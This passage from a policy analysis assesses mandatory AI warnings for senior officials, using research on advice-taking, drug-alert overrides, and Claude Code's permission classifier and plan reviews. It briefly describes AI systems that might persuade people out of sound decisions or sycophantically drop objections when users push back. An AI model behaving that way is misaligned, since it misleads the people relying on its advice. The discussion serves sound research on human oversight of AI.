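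The official with the faulty payment list is in this position. The agent's command does what the official said, and although the classifier might rate it as damaging, it treats a clear instruction as authorization. Anthropic tried a version that was given only the agent's commands and not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested, so the company kept the messages. This is a reasonable choice for a programming tool, since users would soon abandon a tool that refused direct orders. However, the check gives the least protection to a principal whose instructions are clear but mistaken.

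The experiments also did not measure whether people or classifiers notice that the task itself is a mistake. Anthropic's testers faced a dangerous command slipped in among the agent's requests, and its comparison of real sessions separated out harm the user had explicitly requested. Yan defined overreach as going beyond the assigned task.

An approval prompt gives the official only slightly more protection, because someone who trusts the list will probably approve a command that carries it out. But the prompt offers a last chance to reconsider, and a plan offers a better one. If the plan shows that 4,000 people will lose their payments tomorrow, an official who expected 40 may well stop. An automated check that approves the action without asking the official removes that chance.

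Organizations can prevent some mistakes by adding rules to auto mode that forbid certain actions even when a user requests them, much as hospitals block a few drug combinations outright. But somebody has to identify those actions beforehand, and stopping payments may be a normal part of the official's job. To catch the faulty list, the system would have to check whether the instruction makes sense, for example by comparing the list with last month's, and then ask the official about any discrepancy.

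## Applying the evidence to mandatory AI warnings for senior decision-makers

The people in these studies were mostly doctors, web users, programmers and paid online workers. The official with the faulty payment list outranks nearly all of them, probably knows the field well and has little time. Any of these differences might change how the official responds to a warning.

### Does power make people discount advice?

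Psychologists usually study advice with an estimation task. Someone guesses that a jar holds $20 in coins, learns that another person guessed $30, and then gives a final answer. If the final answer is $23, they have moved 30% of the way, and researchers call this share the weight of advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described in neutral terms and 48% when the adviser was described as good.

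*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports two experiments that used this task. Participants made their estimates, then spent a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over others or a time when they lacked it. They then saw the advice and could change their answers. *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) used a very similar method.

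| Experiment | Participants | Weight of advice, low power | Control group | High power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, coins in jars | 254 adults online | 28% | 26% | 19% |
| See and colleagues, university tuition | 126 students | 25% | – | 19% |
| Tost and colleagues, coins in jars | 132 students | 63% | – | 14% |

In both experiments by See and colleagues, people who had written about having power were also more confident in their first estimates, though those estimates were no more accurate than anyone else's. In the tuition experiment, the high-power group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 12, so the evidence that power made people less accurate is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

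The effect in the experiment by Tost and colleagues is five to eight times as large. They also report that people who felt powerful gave an expert's advice no more weight than a novice's. If that is right, a good record wouldn't lead powerful people to give an AI system's advice more weight. This paper should be treated with caution, though, because Harvard investigated concerns about the work of one of its authors, Francesca Gino, and revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Byrne's *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025) quotes her denial of any academic misconduct.

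Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, lists Gino as having helped collect the data for all four experiments in this paper. Nobody has vetted these reports, and helping to collect data is not evidence of misconduct. Still, the smaller effect that See and colleagues found seems a safer basis for a forecast, because Gino is not an author of their paper.

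Even that effect may not carry over to people with real power. See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree. The participants rated their own power at work, and their coworkers rated how far they took advice. After the researchers controlled for gender and for how good a leader the person seemed, people at the top of the power scale scored only about a quarter of a point lower on a six-point scale of advice-taking than people at the bottom. Without those controls, the correlation was −0.09, which chance could explain. So the study that comes closest to power at work shows the weakest effect, though its participants were much less senior than someone running a ministry. They were 28 on average and had about seven people reporting to them.

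Leaders could also take less advice because of their personalities. *Some people heed advice less than others* (Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich) reports three studies with 793 participants. Those with more "agency" (roughly, assertiveness and drive) took less advice because they felt more competent. If organizations tend to promote such people, their leaders will discount advice even if power itself has no effect on them.

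An obedient AI system might add to the problem. *Power and decision making* argues that people may feel powerful when they use digital assistants that behave like low-ranking humans, though it leaves open whether this feeling has the same effects as power over people.

### Experts who discount advice, and executives who follow it

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers the same four questions, including how likely Britain was to formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Everyone answered, saw the same advice attributed either to people or to an algorithm, and answered again.

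The professionals gave the advice 0.60 standard deviations less weight. The online workers trusted the algorithm more than they trusted people, but the professionals heavily discounted both. When the advice came from an algorithm, the online workers made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

This result doesn't seem to reflect experts rightly discounting an adviser who knew less than they did, because the two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people. The groups did differ in other ways. All but three of the professionals were men, and the professionals were seven years older on average. The accuracy result also rests on only three events, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, so anyone who ignored it was probably better off. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one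 did on 29 December.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues let people choose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% chose it over their own. These people hadn't yet made an estimate, whereas the official would get the warning after deciding and would already have a judgement to defend.

Other experiments suggest that leaders follow AI too readily. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Discussion with peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. Everyone forecast the same stock, so the optimistic forecasts could have been more accurate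 if Nvidia had performed better. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, describe an experiment on research investment with 150 senior participants and also warn of over-reliance.

Leaders may welcome an AI's advice when it encourages them and discount it when it objects, which would reconcile these results with the national security study. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments received an objection to their own decision. It would be easy to test by giving executives the same analysis either as support for their plan or as a warning against it.

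### Senior and junior doctors

Logs from one hospital show senior doctors overriding drug alerts less often than junior doctors, the opposite of what we would expect from the power experiments. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) analyzed 102,887 alerts from the emergency department of a large teaching hospital in Seoul in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64% of their alerts, while the more senior fellows overrode 61% and faculty 56%. After adjustment for specialty, patients and the type of alert, a faculty member's odds of overriding an alert were 27% lower than a resident's.

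The number of alerts may explain this better than rank does. Residents received about 260 alerts each over 18 months, and faculty about 17. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, apparently from the same hospital, reports that override rates over 18 months rose more among trainees and fellows than among faculty, and more among doctors who received more alerts. The alerts in both studies were lines of text that never blocked the screen, so some of the overrides may have been alerts that a doctor didn't see.

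Published counts from the Boston chart review by Slight and colleagues imply that reviewers judged 42% of staff physicians' overrides to be mistakes, compared with 21% for everyone else, who were mostly less experienced or not physicians. The researchers' test of the link with seniority gave p = 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that staff physicians were less likely to do what they had promised when overriding an alert. The New York physicians also accepted fewer drug alerts than nurse practitioners did, though both groups overrode nearly all of them.

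Time and setting may matter more than rank or profession. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched staff respond to 119 alerts on three heart wards in London (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). Staff overrode 80% of the alerts during ward rounds, when a senior doctor leads the team from bed to bed, and 51% at other times.

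Most of the reliable difference between rounds and other times came from one alert, which prompted staff to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Staff overrode it 14 times out of 15 on rounds and 6 times out of 19 otherwise. They normally did these assessments in the afternoon and had no time for one before the round moved on. Time pressure is a plausible cause, but so is the alert's poor timing, and Bell and colleagues didn't separate the two. On one ward, the senior doctors made the decisions without using the software, so only the juniors who typed the orders saw the alerts.

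On this evidence, rank has a modest and uncertain influence. The number and timing of warnings seem to matter more, and a rule can control both.

### Where leaders differ from doctors

A leader makes fewer decisions than a hospital doctor and repeats them less often. This should slow habituation, because warnings would be further apart and less alike. But it also gives leaders fewer chances to learn how useful the warnings are.

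Reviewers can also rarely check whether a leader was right. A pharmacist can look up a dose, but reviewers may still disagree ten years later about whether a merger or a change in benefits policy was a mistake. A regulator would then have no good equivalent of the chart review and might fall back on the override rate, the least informative figure available. Plain factual errors, such as last year's names on a list or an extra zero in a budget, are an exception because anyone can check them. A mandate limited to such errors would be much easier to evaluate.

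Much of a leader's work goes through staff. If an aide types the instruction, the aide sees the warning and must decide whether to take the bad news to a leader who has already made up their mind. The junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues were in this position, and said they clicked through the warnings.

Doctors seldom have the authority to remove an alert, though their complaints in Gunma got two removed. A minister or chief executive can tell the supplier to turn a warning off, or can move the work to another system. In a government, the body that would enforce the mandate may report to the person the warnings are meant to slow down.

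The last difference could favor warnings. A drug alert shows everyone the same text, but a capable AI system can point out that 3,960 of the 4,000 names were not on last month's list. If the official replies that a new law added them, the system can check and withdraw the objection. It would then resemble the pharmacists in Leuven, who dealt with the particular patient and persuaded doctors 79% of the time. However, a system that argues well can also talk someone out of a sound decision, and one that tends to agree with users may drop its objection as soon as the official pushes back. How often each of these happens would depend on the system, so the results of a trial with one model might not apply to the next.

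### An illustrative forecast

The figures in this forecast are assumptions, chosen to show how the number of warnings depends on the detector and the scope of the rule. An official's office makes 12,500 decisions a year, or 50 each working day. Each year, 25 decisions are seriously mistaken, and the AI detector flags 20 of them. The first two columns differ only in how many sound decisions the detector also flags. The third column uses the detector that flags more sound decisions, but applies it only to the 250 largest decisions, which include ten of the mistakes.

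| | Flags 20% of sound decisions | Flags 1% of sound decisions | Flags 20%, largest decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 12,500 | 12,500 | 250 |
| Serious mistakes flagged | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| False warnings | 2,495 | 125 | 48 |
| Frequency of warnings | About ten a day | About one every two days | About one a week |
| Share of warnings that are right | 0.8% | 14% | 14% |
| Reading time for each true warning, at two minutes a warning | 4.2 hours | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |

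Limiting the rule to large decisions makes the poor detector's warnings as credible as the good detector's, but it leaves 15 of the 25 mistakes unchecked. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the smaller decisions do and whether anyone can tell beforehand which decisions are large. The faulty list, for example, might have looked like routine administration.

Existing hospital software falls between the first two columns. In the Seoul study by Park and colleagues, 10.5% of orders triggered an alert. About 7% of the alerts reviewed were relevant, though the reviewed sample may understate the true share.

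An AI system might do better, but the performance in the second column would be hard to reach. It requires a d′ (a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory) of about 3.2, compared with 1.7 for the first column. Claude Code's classifier had an even lower false-alarm rate in an early test, but judging whether an instruction is wise is harder than judging whether an action matches an instruction.

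The share of warnings that are correct also depends heavily on how often the official is wrong. If 125 rather than 25 of the 12,500 decisions were serious mistakes, the shares in the first two columns would rise to about 4% and 45%. Mandated warnings would therefore work best for careless officials, but those officials may be the least inclined to read them.

Estimating how many mistakes the warnings prevent requires a response rate. The nearest available figures come from Anthropic's testers, who refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An official who gets ten warnings a day reaches the fiftieth in a week, while one who gets a warning every two days takes about four months and has time between warnings for attention to recover. Heeding 5% of the true warnings in the first column would prevent one serious mistake a year, and heeding 17% of those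 in the second would prevent three or four.

The official will also abandon some sound decisions because of false warnings. If this happens with 2% of false warnings, the first system makes them abandon about 50 sound decisions a year and the second only two or three. The first system is worth having only if a serious mistake does more than 50 times as much harm as abandoning a sound decision, even before counting the hours spent reading warnings. Real response rates could be several times higher or lower because the testers, unlike an official, had nothing at stake.

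### Five forms of mandate

Suppose the law required a warning on every decision a senior official made. The official would see 50 warnings a day, and one in 500 would mark a serious mistake. The override rate should exceed 99%, and nearly all of those overrides would be right. A better test than the override rate would be to add known errors to some decisions, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect. The evidence on habituation suggests that officials would catch fewer than one in ten of these errors after the first month. By then, many would probably have told an assistant to click through the warnings for them. Habituation could also spread to similar-looking warnings, so the law could leave officials less protected than they were without it.

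Ranking warnings by severity should work better, as long as the top rank stays rare. A trial with leaders might find an improvement like the one in the two-hospital comparison, but it would have to compare responses to the same kinds of warning with and without ranks. Developers would be tempted to put too many warnings in the top rank to avoid blame. The harder problem is that experts already struggle to rank drug pairs, and policies are much less well understood. A ranking would probably reflect how big a decision is but not how likely it is to be wrong.

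Requiring officials to write a reason for overriding a warning will probably change few decisions unless someone whose opinion matters to them can read it, as colleagues could in the antibiotic trial. A regulator could test this by randomly telling some officials that an auditor will read their reasons and others that their reasons will only be stored. If the claim is right, the first group will change their decisions more often.

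Doctors who wanted to get past the box asking for an override reason typed nonsense. An official could have an AI system write a fluent reason in seconds, which an auditor would find much harder to spot. Requiring a reason can also cause errors. One London prescriber described forgetting to complete an override while entering a batch of drugs, so the patient's potassium was never prescribed. The most serious harm may come from defensive decisions. An official who expects an inquiry to read the record may drop a sound but unusual plan because following the warning is easier to justify.

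Requiring a second person's consent should change the most decisions, as the nearly hard stop did in Philadelphia. How many it changes will depend on how freely that person can refuse. A deputy would find it harder to refuse a minister than a hospital pharmacist would to refuse a doctor, because the deputy works for the minister. If a trial assigned flagged decisions at random to a deputy or to an officer from another department, the deputy would probably approve nearly all of them and the outside officer noticeably fewer. Officials could get around the requirement by choosing a compliant partner, splitting a large decision into small ones or declaring an emergency. Some emergencies would be real, like the four urgent cases that the stop delayed in Philadelphia. It also isn't obvious, in principle, why an unelected official should have a veto over an elected minister, or why an AI system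 should decide when that veto applies.

Reviewing plans instead of single actions fits a leader's work best. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions, though not necessarily because they had found mistakes. The prediction is that officials will catch more errors of scale, such as 4,000 names where they expected 40, in a plan than in a request to approve the final step. Reviewing a plan is not expected to help them catch more errors in its premises, because an official who believes that everyone on the list has died would find a plan to stop 4,000 payments reasonable.

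Officials would probably work around a mandatory warning by approving a vague plan early and letting the details change afterwards. A rule could require a new review when the number of people affected or the amount of money rises above a set limit. A harder problem is that the AI system writes the plan and so determines what the official notices.

### Testing existing rules and proposals

The American chatbot laws already require an AI system to interrupt its user with a message that is the same for everyone and unrelated to any decision. These messages most closely resemble a warning on every decision, and will probably work just as poorly.

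Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for people who supervise AI agents are more promising. Reserving approvals for matters that need human judgement would have much the same effect as limiting the rule to large decisions. Their advice that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's is less suitable here. It helps someone who is checking the AI's work, but the official has already formed a view, and writing that view down could entrench it. See and colleagues note that people are especially likely to discount advice once they have made an initial judgement.

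The system might avoid this by asking the official, before showing the plan, how many people the order should affect. An official who answers 40 and then sees that the plan affects 4,000 has found the error themselves and has no advice to resist. A trial could compare this question with an ordinary warning that states the same discrepancy.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. For leaders, this may be the only practical way to find out whether warnings work, because few of their real decisions have a checkable answer. But leaders would have to agree to be tested and to let someone else see the results.
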